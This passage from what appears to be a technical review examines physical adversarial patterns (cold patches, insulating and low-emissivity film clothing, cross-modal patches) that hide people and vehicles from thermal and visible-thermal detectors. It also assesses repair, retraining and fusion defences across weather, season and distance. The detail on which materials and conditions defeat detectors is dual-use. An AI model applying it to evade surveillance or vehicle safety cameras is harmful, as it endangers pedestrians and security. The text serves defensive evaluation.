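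*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested the same type of repair on cold patches aimed at a model that matches infrared images with words. An attack counted as successful if the model named anything other than a person. Over 300 images, the attack success rate was 94.33% without a defence, 45.33% when the repair method had to find the patch itself, and 24.67% when it was given the location.

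Repair therefore worked much better here than against UPPA. One reason may be that the pattern here is made of thin curved lines, about 1% as wide as the person is tall. UPPA's blocks are at least four times as wide, which leaves less of the nearby body to fill them from. The tasks also differ, because a detector has to find the person as well as recognise one. The images were synthetic, made from visible-light photographs.

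Neither result is strong evidence against DIFFender, which repaints with a far more capable model. In the visible-light tests with adaptive attacks, classifiers protected by DIFFender were at least 88% accurate against one common patch, while those protected by digital watermarking were about 1% accurate or less. But DIFFender has to find the patch before it can repaint it, and nobody has tested it against UPPA.

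Smoothness alone doesn't stop a diffusion model from removing a pattern. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, found such models useful against distortions ranging from coarse to fine. They did not study infrared images, however, and a distortion spread over an image is a different problem from a cold block that hides part of a body.

### A cold pack, a bag or a thick coat?

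A repair method has to identify which parts of an image don't belong. In visible light, an adversarial patch often has a garish texture that ordinary objects don't have. In a thermal image, a cold pack, a rucksack and a padded coat can all appear as the same dark shape on a warm body, and the image may contain nothing to distinguish them.

In visible-light tests, ordinary-looking patterns were harder to find and remove than abstract ones. With one classifier, Wei, Kang and colleagues raised accuracy from 0% to 88.3% against an abstract patch, but only from 39.8% to 53.5% against realistic stickers. Heat patterns may be more like the stickers. When Hu and colleagues asked twenty volunteers to rate how natural several infrared patterns looked, UPPA scored 3.60 out of 5 and the others scored between 2.55 and 3.20. The researchers attribute UPPA's higher score to its resemblance to folds in clothing.

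Repair can remove real people from an image or add people who weren't there. A program that mistakes a dark coat for a patch may paint over the wearer with background. One that finds a cold panel beside a warm wall might fill the gap with a plausible body. DIFFender's losses on unattacked images show that repair can hide real people. Nobody has counted the people added by repair in infrared, because these studies report only how many real people the detector misses.

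Visible-light defences show both kinds of error. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared several methods on 540 photographs of printed patches. PAD, which had done well on stored images, tended to mistake people for patches. In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) found that detectors sometimes reported an object where PAD had blacked out a patch. Blacking out is an especially poor choice for thermal images because insulation on a body also appears as a black area.

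*DisPatch* avoids blank areas by regenerating the whole picture. It covers the image with a checkerboard, has a diffusion model fill the hidden squares from the visible ones, and repeats this with the squares swapped. It then replaces the areas that changed most. On visible-light photographs of people, this raised average mAP under attack from 0.686 to 0.893 and slightly improved it on clean images.

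The method would probably do worse on a heat pattern. If a uniformly cold patch is larger than a square, the squares around each hidden one are also cold, so the model is likely to fill in the hidden square as cold. The patch would then change very little, and the program would leave it in place.

An operator who mainly wants a warning can skip repainting, because POD's patch class marks a suspected patch without changing the image.

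### What if the attacker knows about the repair?

DIFFender has been tested against adaptive attacks only in visible light. Wei, Kang and colleagues gave the attacker access to the whole defence and replaced the steps that have no usable gradient, such as the threshold, with smooth approximations. With patches covering 5% of the image, a standard classifier with this defence kept 88.3% accuracy against one such attack and 71.9% against another. When the first attack used patches covering 15%, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

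The attacks in the infrared tests targeted only the detector. An attacker who knew about DIFFender could look for a pattern that the diffusion model treats as normal, such as the outline of a bag. A patch that is less cold might also escape notice. Yong and colleagues optimised their shapes in several shades and found that even a light grey one (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) hid many people. A fair test would optimise the patch's shape, position and shade against the repair step and the detector together.

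The lack of such tests also makes it hard to compare repair with retraining. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, adversarial training lowered the old patch's success rate to 15.33%, compared with 45.33% and 24.67% for the two forms of repair. When the researchers optimised the patch again, the rate after adversarial training rose to 78.00%. They did not do the same for the repair methods, whose rates might rise as sharply.

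### Running cost

Unlike a repair method, a retrained detector needs no extra processing for each image. The developer retrains it once, which takes only a few extra minutes in POD's case.

The DIFFender study does not report running times in seconds. Locating a patch takes six single-step predictions, two for each of the three repeats, and repainting takes a full series of steps. Wei, Kang and colleagues propose repainting only when a patch is found, on the grounds that attacks are rare. The time saved depends on how often bags and coats trigger repainting.

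On an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, *DisPatch* took 0.28 seconds to regenerate an image and 0.04 seconds to replace the suspect areas, which allows about three images per second. PAD took more than a minute per image. A car at 40 km/h travels about 3.6 metres in the 0.32 seconds *DisPatch* needs before the detector can start. Ma and colleagues recommend *DisPatch* mainly for work without a deadline, such as searching surveillance video after an incident.

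## Does adding a visible-light camera help?

A cold pack and a rucksack can look the same in a thermal image, but they usually look different in a colour image. Many heat patterns also leave the wearer looking ordinary in visible light. For example, the 3D-modelled coat has its insulating patches on the inside, so a detector that uses colour images should still find the person.

Kim, Yu and Ro (2023), in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, measured how much a second image can help. They drew patches into pairs of visible and thermal images and attacked a detector that uses both. These are its AP scores for finding people:

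| Images attacked | Researchers' surveillance images | FLIR street images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 19.5% |

Attacking only the thermal image or only the visible-light image lowered the detector's score by 7 to 14 points. Attacking both lowered it by 82 points on the first dataset and 57 on the second, about three times the two separate losses combined. A clean image therefore makes up for much of the damage to the other image. Kim and colleagues didn't test the same thermal pattern on a detector with only a thermal camera, so exactly how much is unclear.

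A clean visible image doesn't always help this much. One combined detector lost most of its accuracy to the hot lamp described earlier, although the visible image was unchanged.

### How a detector combines two images

Early fusion merges the thermal and visible-light images before the network processes them. Middle fusion processes each image in its own first layers, then merges the resulting features. Late fusion runs a full detector on each image and merges the resulting boxes and scores. An operator can also keep two separate detectors and decide what to do when they disagree.

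Late fusion is the easiest to follow in numbers. One common rule treats the two scores as independent evidence. If a person and an empty scene are equally likely beforehand, the combined score is

p = p_v p_t / (p_v p_t + (1 − p_v)(1 − p_t))

where p_v is the visible score and p_t the thermal score. Suppose both are 0.9 by day, which gives a combined score of 0.99. A heat pattern that lowers the thermal score to 0.2 lowers the combined score only to 0.69, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 still finds the person. In the dark, the visible image may give no evidence either way, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. The combined score then equals the thermal score, and the same pattern hides the person.

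The rule also makes an attack on both cameras more damaging. If each score falls to 0.3, the combined score is 0.16, lower than either.

### Why the cameras can't check each other at night

A consistency check compares detections from the thermal and visible-light cameras and raises an alert when a person appears in only one set. In daylight, it should catch someone wearing an ordinary heat pattern, because the pattern hides them only from the thermal detector.

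On an unlit road, the visible-light detector may miss every pedestrian. If a heat pattern also hides a pedestrian from the thermal detector, the two outputs match and the check raises no flag. If an attacker creates a false person in the thermal image, the detectors disagree, but they also disagree about every real pedestrian, so the disagreement doesn't reveal the attack.

Aaryan and Zhou point out that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight when visible contrast is poor. Without further checks, a false heat signature can then determine the result. They call for explicit checks between the cameras that account for each one's current reliability, but they don't test any.

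Half of the surveillance images that Kim and colleagues collected show night scenes, but they don't give separate scores for day and night. A thermal-only attack lowered the overall score by 13.5 points, and the loss at night may be much larger.

### Patterns that work on both cameras

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, based their attack on shape because both visible-light and infrared cameras capture it. Their patch, called UAP in the DIFFender tests, is a piece of white insulation that looks white in visible light and dark in infrared but has the same outline in both.

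The search places points around a circle, moves them and joins them with a smooth curve. Each point must stay in its own sector of the circle, which keeps the outline from crossing itself. For each camera, the method measures progress by

d = (s₀ − s) / (s₀ − q)

where s₀ is the detector's original score for the person, s is the score with the patch, and q is the detection threshold. If the score starts at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.7, a patch that brings the score down to 0.80 has made 60% of the necessary progress. The search tries to raise the smaller of the two cameras' values, so it can't succeed by fooling only the easier camera. When the researchers used the sum of the two values instead, the attack success rate fell from 73.33% to 50.83%.

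That rate counts only people whom both detectors missed. Plain shapes of the same size in the same places averaged 5.23%. Some of the effect came from covering part of the person, since a plain circle lowered AP in infrared by 42 points, compared with 74 for the optimised shape. A longer version of the study, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), also optimised the patch's position and raised the success rate to 83.33%.

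In filmed tests, the original patch succeeded in 73.50% of frames from the front, 57.00% outdoors and 46.50% at 30 degrees to the side. The detection threshold was a lenient 0.7, and the researchers filmed no plain patch for comparison. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes a more direct approach, in which a cold patch is fixed to the back of a printed poster and each half is optimised separately.

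A suit can cover more viewing angles. Kim and colleagues printed a visible pattern on fabric and covered parts of it with low-emissivity films, which let through about 70% of visible light so the print still shows. Two types of film, with emissivities of 0.06 and 0.4, and the bare fabric give three thermal shades. Using three shades reduced AP by 82.3 points, compared with 59.2 points for two. The researchers filmed a wearer turning on the spot 6.5 metres away and standing at 6 to 12 metres, but they report success only in graphs by angle and distance.

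Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, avoided dimming the print by making each small square of the clothing either printed fabric or aluminium film. The optimiser must choose the colours and the film positions together, since a square covered in film can't have a printed colour. At each step, it adjusts only the colours in a random 70% of the squares and only the material in the rest. This raised success rates in digital tests from 46–88% to at least 98.8%.

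Long and colleagues used printed colours on vehicles to attack both visible-light and infrared detectors. They photographed colour charts in sunlight with visible-light and infrared cameras and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour would look in infrared. The optimiser could then adjust the colours according to their effect on both detectors.

Their overall success rate seems to be the average of the separate rates for visible and infrared images, not the share of vehicles hidden from both cameras. Against YOLOv5 on the researchers' own drone images, the overall rate was 71.5%, which is exactly the average of 69.2% for visible images and 73.8% for infrared images. The same is true for YOLOv8. The share of vehicles hidden from both cameras could be anywhere from 43% to 69% for YOLOv5.

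| Attack | Digital result | Digital control | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified patch | ASR 73.3% | Plain shapes, 5.2% | ASR 73.5% from the front, no control |
| Film-covered suit | AP −82.3 points | Thermal pattern only, −13.5 | Filmed, no overall rate |
| Fabric-and-film clothing | ASR 98.8–100% | Random pattern, 0.2–15.6% | ASR 61.2–79.2%, random pattern 8.8–21.5% |
| CDUPatch | ASR 71.5% | Random patch, 15.6% | Filmed from drones, no overall rate |

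### Does the type of fusion matter?

The fabric-and-film clothing has the strongest physical evidence. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues filmed five volunteers from all sides at 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. They took 5,220 pairs of images and counted the people each detector missed at a threshold of 0.6:

| Worn or held | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
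|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Unified patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Optimised clothing | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

Clothing with a random pattern hid people barely more often than ordinary clothes did, so almost all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. The unified patch did much worse than in its inventors' test, probably because this test included views from the side and back.

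All three fused detectors missed more people in the optimised clothing than either single-camera detector did. This shows that fusion offers little protection against someone who has prepared for both cameras. It doesn't prove that fusion makes a detector weaker, because only the single-camera detectors were versions of YOLOv11. The late-fusion detector also merges its scores probabilistically, and a rule like the one above combines two low scores into an even lower one.

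Patterns made for one kind of fusion don't always work on another. In digital tests, clothing optimised against the early-fusion detector hid only 11.2% of people from the late-fusion detector and 1.0% from the two separate YOLOv11 detectors. But the same clothing hid 96.2% of people from a different late-fusion detector, so late fusion isn't safer in itself.

An attacker can also target several designs at once. One pattern, optimised against early, middle and late fusion and the separate detectors, had success rates of 96.2% to 100% against them. Against four other systems not used in the optimisation, its success rates were 76.4% to 99.0%. The lowest was against AR-CNN, a middle-fusion detector designed for images that don't line up perfectly.

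### Exploiting images that don't line up

Most fused detectors are designed on the assumption that an object occupies the same place in both images. CamoShift, the 2026 attack on vehicle detectors by Zhu, Ming and colleagues, violates this assumption. It first generates a patch that looks like a natural texture, such as rust or dried mud. It then cuts the vehicle out of the stored infrared image, fills the gap and pastes the vehicle back slightly to one side. The largest shift in each direction is 12, 24 or 48 pixels, depending on the vehicle's size.

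Against COMO, a detector with a component for correcting such offsets, the camouflaged patch alone had a success rate of 44.2% on drone images, compared with 3.3% for a random patch. Adding the shift raised the camouflaged patch's rate to 60.2%, and balancing the attack against the camouflage during optimisation raised it to 64.2%.

In these rates, a vehicle counts as hidden only if the detector misses it at both the original and the shifted position. The usual measure checks only the original position, and it gives a success rate of 93.7% against YOLOv8, compared with 78.4% under the stricter measure. In about 15% of cases, the detector still found the vehicle, but in the wrong place. That could confuse a targeting or braking system, but it would still alert a guard.

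The tests were digital. To produce the shift in practice, the attacker would have to tamper with the video or wait for the cameras to drift out of alignment. Zhu, Ming and colleagues justify the shift by citing real differences in exposure time, frame rate and sensor readout. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between pictures taken 20 milliseconds apart. At 5 centimetres per pixel, that is a shift of six pixels.

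The study doesn't test a shift without a patch, so it is unclear how many vehicles a fused detector would miss because of poor synchronisation alone. Before considering attacks, an operator could measure this by shifting one image of each pair in an ordinary test set.

### Defences that use both cameras

A developer can train a fused detector on image pairs in which either the visible or the thermal image, chosen at random, is blanked or given an adversarial patch. The labels stay the same, so the network has to learn to find people from either image. At best, this would recover the 7 to 14 points that the detector of Kim and colleagues lost when they attacked one image. It wouldn't help much when both images contain a pattern, because the network would have no clean image to use.

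None of the attack studies described here tested this kind of training. The nearest result is from Wei and colleagues, who found that general adversarial training lowered the unified patch's success rate from 73.33% to 50.00%. They don't say whether they optimised the patch again for the retrained detectors.

Another option is to weight each camera by its reliability. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier detector that measures scene brightness and adjusts the balance between the two images. This makes sense for ordinary darkness, but it also lets an attacker infer from the brightness when a thermal pattern alone will be enough.

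The detector they attacked estimates its own uncertainty, which its designers intended as a remedy for misaligned cameras. They had full access to this detector and reduced its AP to 12.1%, so the defence failed against attackers who knew about the fusion. Uncertainty estimates may help little here because an optimised pattern can make a detector miss a person while reporting low uncertainty.

Consistency tests have the least supporting evidence. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tried eight defences against their adversarial clothing, including adversarial training, JPEG compression and three methods designed for patches, and the attack's success rate stayed at 70% or more. None of the eight compares the visible and thermal images. The researchers could test a consistency check on their existing footage by comparing how often only one of the separate detectors found the person in adversarial clothes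 and in ordinary clothes. An attacker who knew about the check would try to make both detectors miss the person in the same frames.

### Should one camera be enough to raise an alarm?

An operator with two separate detectors has to choose how to combine their results. If either detector can raise an alarm, a person stays hidden only when both miss. In the physical clothing test, the visible detector missed 61.2% of wearers and the thermal one missed 64.4%, so at most 61.2% escaped both. The fused detectors did worse, missing 73.5% to 79.2%, although part of the difference may come from the choice of YOLOv11.

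However, a false person in either image also raises an alarm, so the burned-in shapes and reflections described earlier would still work. Requiring both detectors to agree would stop most of these false alarms, but a person could then hide with an ordinary heat pattern, without fooling the visible camera. Letting either detector raise the alarm suits a guarded fence, where someone can check a false alarm by looking at the screen. A car that brakes for every false person could cause a crash, so it needs more evidence before it acts, such as radar or several consecutive images.

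Adding a visible-light camera makes an attack harder mainly in good light, when the attacker needs a visible pattern as well as a thermal one. Passers-by can easily notice a suit covered in bright print and foil. In the dark, the attacker doesn't need the visible pattern, and a plain coat with hidden patches may be enough. Floodlights would restore much of the second camera's value at a fixed site, but a drone or a car on an unlit road has to rely on the thermal image.

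## Does robustness hold when temperature and weather change?

A drone or car that relies on a thermal camera needs it to work in every season. A change of weather can weaken the heat pattern, the detector or both, and a single attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between these effects. If fewer people in patterned coats escape detection in July, the detector may be robust to the pattern, or the pattern may be weaker.

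### How a pattern loses its contrast

A thermal detector needs contrast between a person and the background. Sunlit ground warms in the morning and cools in the evening, so on some days it matches the temperature of a person's clothes twice. During these periods, which engineers call thermal crossover, the person almost disappears from the image even without an attack. In hotter conditions, the ground is warmer than the person, who appears dark against a bright background.

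A pattern has its own crossover, when the patches look as warm as the clothing around them. Insulation creates contrast only while the air is cooler than the skin. As a rough model, the surface temperature of clothing in the shade is

T = Tₐ + f(T_skin − Tₐ)

where Tₐ is the air temperature and f is smaller for better insulation. Suppose that f is 0.5 for a light coat and 0.2 where the coat has an insulating patch, and that the skin is at 34 °C. The patch is then cooler than the coat by 0.3 × (34 − Tₐ). That is about 10 °C in freezing air, but only about 1 °C when the air is at 30 °C.

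This fits a remark by Zhu and colleagues that above about 30 °C, the patches on their 3D-modelled coat are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern doesn't show clearly. They suggest this as one possible reason the coat worked slightly less well outdoors than indoors. They don't report success rates at different temperatures, so the 30 °C figure is not a measured limit.

### Which patterns stay visible?

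The table shows the same model's results for three kinds of weather, assuming a cold pack keeps the surface at 24 °C and a warm pack keeps it at 45 °C. The film has an emissivity of 0.1 and reflects the background. The numbers in brackets are differences from the bare coat.

| Apparent temperature | Cold night | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0 °C | 18 °C | 32 °C |
| Background | 0 °C | 20 °C | 45 °C |
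| Bare coat | 17 °C | 26 °C | 33 °C |
| Insulating patch | 7 °C (−10) | 21 °C (−5) | 32 °C (−1) |
| Cold pack | 24 °C (+7) | 24 °C (−2) | 24 °C (−9) |
| Warm pack | 45 °C (+28) | 45 °C (+19) | 45 °C (+12) |
| Low-emissivity film | 2 °C (−15) | 21 °C (−5) | 44 °C (+11) |

Insulation is easiest to see in the cold and is barely visible on the hot day. In the street scene used earlier, where a 20 °C range spans the full grey scale, its contrast falls from about 130 grey levels in the cold to about 8 on the hot day. Adversarial training on small pixel changes typically covers changes of up to 8 levels, so it would cover this attack only in weather hot enough to make the attack nearly useless.

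Unlike insulation, cold packs are darkest relative to the coat on the hot day. In this model they match the coat when the air is at 14 °C. In colder air, a pack still at 24 °C would look like a warm patch, although a real pack could stay that warm only while it had heat to give off. Hot weather therefore doesn't protect a detector from heat patterns in general, because it helps cold packs as much as it weakens insulation.

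The film changes from dark to bright as the background becomes warmer than the coat. Warm packs are brighter than the coat in all three cases. On the hot day, they also match the background, so parts of the body may look like gaps with the road visible behind them.

### What the attackers' weather tests measured

Attackers prepare for changing weather by varying the simulated scene while they optimise a pattern. For their 3D model, Zhu and colleagues switched at random between the day, night, indoor and outdoor photographs of clothing. They also varied the shade of the patches to imitate changes in air temperature, but apparently by no more than 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), so the simulated patches stayed nearly black. This prepares the pattern for small changes, but not for a hot day when the patches match the coat.

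The researchers then filmed the real coat in different conditions, with 1,200 images for each:

| Weather | ASR | Landscape | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 78.08% | City road | 76.25% |
| Cloudy | 75.83% | Hillside | 77.17% |
| Foggy | 74.58% | Riverside | 75.08% |

The rates are steady across weather conditions, so sunshine evidently didn't make the pattern ineffective. But a sunny day can be cool, and the results don't include air temperatures. They also don't include rates for the random and ordinary coats in each kind of weather. Those rates matter because the ASR in this study counts everyone the detector misses, so if the detector missed more people in fog, the rate would rise for any coat.

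In another test, the ASR fell from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours of wear. Zhu and colleagues present this small decline as evidence that the insulation is stable. Without temperature readings, we can't tell whether the decline came from the patches, the wearer or the weather.

### Patterns that follow their surroundings

AdvDyn, the attack with switchable panels, shows how much a change of place can matter even if the temperature stays the same. Before building the device, Chen and colleagues tested fixed patterns made from foil and tape:

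| Pattern optimised for | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 94.45% | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Open country | 93.26% | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| City | 93.68% | 68.57% | 80.43% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) of 76.55% in the paper's abstract is the mean of the first row, but ASR in that row differs by 42 percentage points between indoors and the city. The country pattern's ASR fell by 60 points when its wearer moved to the city. The choice of pattern made little difference to ASR indoors.

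Chen and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to background texture, such as fine foliage or the straight edges of buildings. The tests therefore don't show whether switching patterns would compensate for a hot day. The wearer's surroundings also have to be known in advance, since the researchers leave automatic, sensor-driven switching to future work.

Temperature would affect the switchable panels much as it affects film. Their emissivity changes by 0.32, so the contrast between the two states is roughly 0.32 times the temperature difference between the panel and whatever it reflects. The measured contrast of 2 to 3 °C implies that the panels were about 6 to 9 °C warmer than their surroundings. If the surroundings were 12 °C warmer than the panels, as on the hot day in the table, the pattern would reverse, with a contrast of about 4 °C. Switching every panel to its other state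 could restore the original pattern, but no setting would create contrast if the panels and surroundings were at the same temperature.

Chen and colleagues also simulate temperature drift during optimisation. They say they make the drift stronger in complex scenes, but the printed formula would make it weaker, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

### How much accuracy do ordinary detectors lose?

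Seasonal changes can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy without any attack. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Long-term Thermal Drift dataset to study this. The dataset includes 298 hours of video, with weather records, from a fixed long-wave camera that filmed the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, over eight months. In some examples, people are brighter than the background in one season and darker than it in another.

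The researchers trained two detectors on 100 images from February and tested them on 100 images from each of three other months. They then added 100 images from March and trained the detectors again. The scores are mAP at the half-overlap threshold:

| Test month | Mean temperature | YOLOv5, February | YOLOv5, with March | Faster R-CNN, February | Faster R-CNN, with March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
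| January | −0.5 °C | 0.793 | 0.869 | 0.640 | 0.699 |
| April | 4.5 °C | 0.486 | 0.664 | 0.256 | 0.391 |
| August | 16.9 °C | 0.483 | 0.611 | 0.318 | 0.338 |

YOLOv5's accuracy fell by about 0.3 between January and August, but it had already fallen that much by April, when the average temperature was only five degrees higher than in January. Temperature alone therefore can't explain the loss. April was also the wettest of the eight months. Across individual images, the correlation between temperature and accuracy was only about 0.26, so a linear fit would explain roughly 7% of the variation.

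Adding the March images improved accuracy in every test, but accuracy also rose in January, so part of the gain must come from having twice as many training images. The training and test sets are also so small that chance could have a large effect on the results. YOLOv5 even did slightly better in all three months when its 100 training images came from the coldest day instead of from all of February.

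A later competition used far more labelled data from the same camera. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,689 two-minute clips labelled for people and three types of vehicle. Entrants could train only on February images. The organisers scored them on eight other months, using the version of mAP that averages over stricter overlaps and so gives lower scores.

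The standard YOLOv5's score fell 53%, from 0.307 in January to 0.144 in July. The winning system's score still fell 38%, from 0.414 to 0.257, although it combined several trained models and linked detections across successive frames. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for all three systems the organisers analysed, including one based on a transformer.

Other factors also affect accuracy. The winner scored highest in September, at 0.478, when the standard detector scored 0.183. Accuracy also rose with humidity, which Johansen and colleagues tentatively attribute to cloud making the scene more even.

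Adding more training images from the same season helped little. The second-placed team used only a week of February data because adding the rest of the month didn't improve its results. A developer preparing a detector for summer would probably gain more from a small set of summer images than from thousands more winter ones.

Data from northern Denmark also covers little hot weather, since the warmest month averages 17 °C. The newer *LTDv2* (2025) provides more than a million frames collected over nine months, with records of temperature, humidity and solar radiation that make it easier to separate their effects. But results from one harbour may not hold in a hot desert or a humid city.

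### Does a defence carry over to another season?

Knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT) depends most directly on temperature, because it uses the ranking of classes by average brightness. In the table, the coat is 17 °C warmer than the background on the cold night but 12 °C cooler on the hot day, so the ranking reverses.

This reversal need not disrupt training. KGAT compares the predicted order with the true order within each image, so it can learn from bright people in one image and dark people in another. But if the training images come only from cool weather, the detector may learn to associate people with brightness, and KGAT's stability measure will overstate how dependable that order is over a whole year.

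Zhao and colleagues name extreme ambient temperatures and large hot objects among the limits. They also found only a slight benefit on images with unstable pairs of classes. A hot object matters because it changes the average grey level inside a labelled box. Suppose a person averages 120 and a car 160. If something at 255 covers 40% of the person's box, the box's average rises to 174 and the person ranks above the car.

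Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the detector the ambient temperature as an extra input. In *Who Cares about the Weather?*, Johansen, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to ordinary thermal detection, using a detector that infers the weather from the image. A defence could use either approach, but it would still need training images from hot weather to learn how to use the extra information.

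In each of KGAT's main tests, the training and test images came from the same dataset, so the results don't show that a detector trained in one season stays robust in another.

Training on random patches (POD) has passed a rough test of robustness to changes in temperature and weather. Strack and colleagues trained on FLIR images and tested against the insulating patch on crops from CVC-14. The two datasets have different scenes and probably different weather, but the researchers don't give scores by temperature.

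POD might also help with seasonal change itself. Its inverted patches turn bright parts of a body dark, which resembles how people look against hot ground, but they cover only part of the person, so they don't reproduce a fully reversed scene. Testing POD on summer images without an attack would show whether it helps.

### Why seasonal drift matters for attacks

The drift studies contain no heat patterns, so they can't show whether a defended detector keeps its advantage in summer, but they do show why tests need to report clean accuracy alongside ASR for each season. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people in winter and 50% in summer. As the pattern fades, ASR could fall from 50% to 10% even though the detector still finds the same 45% of people in insulating coats.

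A weak pattern might also cause more missed detections in an unfamiliar season, when more people already have scores close to the detection threshold. Whether this effect outweighs the loss of contrast probably depends on the material and the conditions that day.

Pasting existing patterns into summer images isn't enough to settle the question. A black patch in a stored image stays black whatever the weather, so the test would exaggerate the effect of insulation on a hot day. The Aalborg images also suit such tests poorly because about 97% of the labelled people cover an area smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, far less than the people in the bulb study.

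A better test would film the same volunteers at several measured air temperatures, such as 5, 15, 25 and 33 °C, in ordinary coats and in coats with optimised or random heat patterns. Researchers could then run an undefended detector and a defended one on the same footage. Results for the ordinary coats would show how much accuracy each detector loses to the weather, and results for the patterned coats would show how much of the pattern's effect remains. A fair test of the defence would also need a pattern optimised against the defended detector at each temperature.

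## Does robustness hold at longer range and on other thermal sensors?

Testing a defence at several temperatures, with one camera at one distance, would not show whether it works at other distances or on other cameras. Most people in the physical tests so far stood within about ten metres of a long-wave camera, but a camera at a guard post or on a drone may film people from hundreds of metres away, perhaps in another infrared band. As distance increases, patterns made of small patches seem to fail before the detector does, but a telephoto lens can make them work again. Patterns also work on images from several cameras, but there is much less evidence that defences do.

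### How many pixels does a person cover?

An object of height h at distance R covers about

n = F × h / R

pixels, where F is the lens's focal length measured in pixels. The FLIR ADAS images come from a FLIR Tau2 camera with 640 by 512 pixels and a 13 mm lens. Strack and colleagues give its field of view as 45 degrees across and 37 degrees high. Half the image height is 256 pixels and spans 18.5 degrees, so F is 256 / tan 18.5°, or about 765 pixels.

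| Distance | Person, 1.75 m | UPPA's whole pattern, 44 cm | One insulating patch, 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 268 pixels | 67 | 9.2 |
| 10 m | 134 pixels | 33 | 4.6 |
| 20 m | 67 pixels | 17 | 2.3 |
| 50 m | 27 pixels | 7 | 0.9 |
| 100 m | 13 pixels | 3 | 0.5 |

The 6 cm patch is one of the 36 in the 3D-modelled coat. UPPA's pattern of cold patches is a quarter as wide as the person is tall. If the software shrinks the image from 640 to 416 pixels across before detection, all these numbers fall by a third.

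With this camera, a person 1.75 metres tall appears 120 pixels tall at 11 metres. The bulb study, AdvIG, UPPA and POD all kept only people taller than 120 pixels, so their tests on FLIR images include only people within about 11 metres. Hu and colleagues say they did this to avoid unstable results on very small targets. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in one second, so its detector has to find people from much farther away.

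### What the distance tests measured

Hu and colleagues filmed people wearing UPPA's cold patches at seven distances. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at 4.8, 5.6 and 6.0 metres, about 97% at 6.6 and 7.2 metres, 87.10% at 7.8 metres and 85.29% at 8.4 metres. The last figure fits 29 people hidden out of 34 whom the detector had found before the attack. (The seven rates average about 95%, slightly more than the overall 92.59% in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference.)

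The single insulating patch, AIP, lost its effect faster. When Wei and colleagues moved the camera back from 4 to 6 metres, ASR fell from 94.67% to 77.25%. They optimise each patch for a single image, with the person at one size, whereas UPPA's search randomly varies the scale. In a separate comparison between 3 and 6 metres, AIP and the "QR code" clothing performed about equally well.

Zhu and colleagues tested the 3D-modelled coat with 100 images at each of eight distances from 3 to 10 metres, with the wearer facing the camera. ASR stayed above 78% up to 8 metres and then dropped quickly, which they attribute to the pattern blurring when the person is small in the image. They had simulated distances of only 2.5 to 5 metres while optimising the coat, so it worked beyond that range. Simulating longer distances might extend its range further.

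### Does distance defeat the pattern or the detector?

Up to 10 metres, the pattern fails rather than the detector. The coat's attack success rate (ASR) counts everyone the detector misses, so it would have risen if the detector itself had started to fail at 9 or 10 metres.

The loss occurs because each pixel averages the temperature over the area it covers. At 100 metres, a 6 cm patch covers about a fifth of one pixel's area, so if the patch is 10 °C cooler than the coat, that pixel reads only about 2 °C cooler. The 12 patches on the coat's front cover about 14% of a 60 by 50 cm area. From far enough away, the whole front looks about 1.4 °C cooler. A random arrangement of the same patches would look the same, so optimising the arrangement no longer helps.

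A detector can find a person from the outline of the body, which is much larger than the patches, so there should be a range of distances at which the camera resolves the person but not the pattern. An intruder who walks towards a wide-angle camera has to cross this range before the pattern starts to work. A system that tracks people from image to image could detect the intruder there and keep an alarm active when later detections fail. None of the attack studies described here tested their patterns against tracking.

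An attacker can respond with larger patches. In digital tests at 2.5 to 5 metres, the 3D-modelled coat had these success rates:

| Patch size | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm | 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 51.30% | 70.07% | 86.38% | 85.95% | 81.31% | 78.12% |

Doubling the patch size from 6 to 12 cm weakened the attack by only about eight points at close range, and a 12 cm patch covers as many pixels at 20 metres as a 6 cm patch does at 10. The large Fourier shapes described earlier still worked between 25 and 35 metres. The eight-metre limit therefore applies to one coat and one camera, and defenders shouldn't assume it applies to heat patterns in general.

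Distance also affects defences. Doubling the distance halves a patch's width in pixels, so total variation minimisation removes twice as much of its contrast, but it also fades the smaller person. A detector trained with random patches on large, nearby people may also need training with smaller patches on people who appear smaller. Of the defences described here, only the camera repairs against hot lamps have results by distance, which their inventors measured at 5 to 20 metres.

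### What a telephoto lens changes

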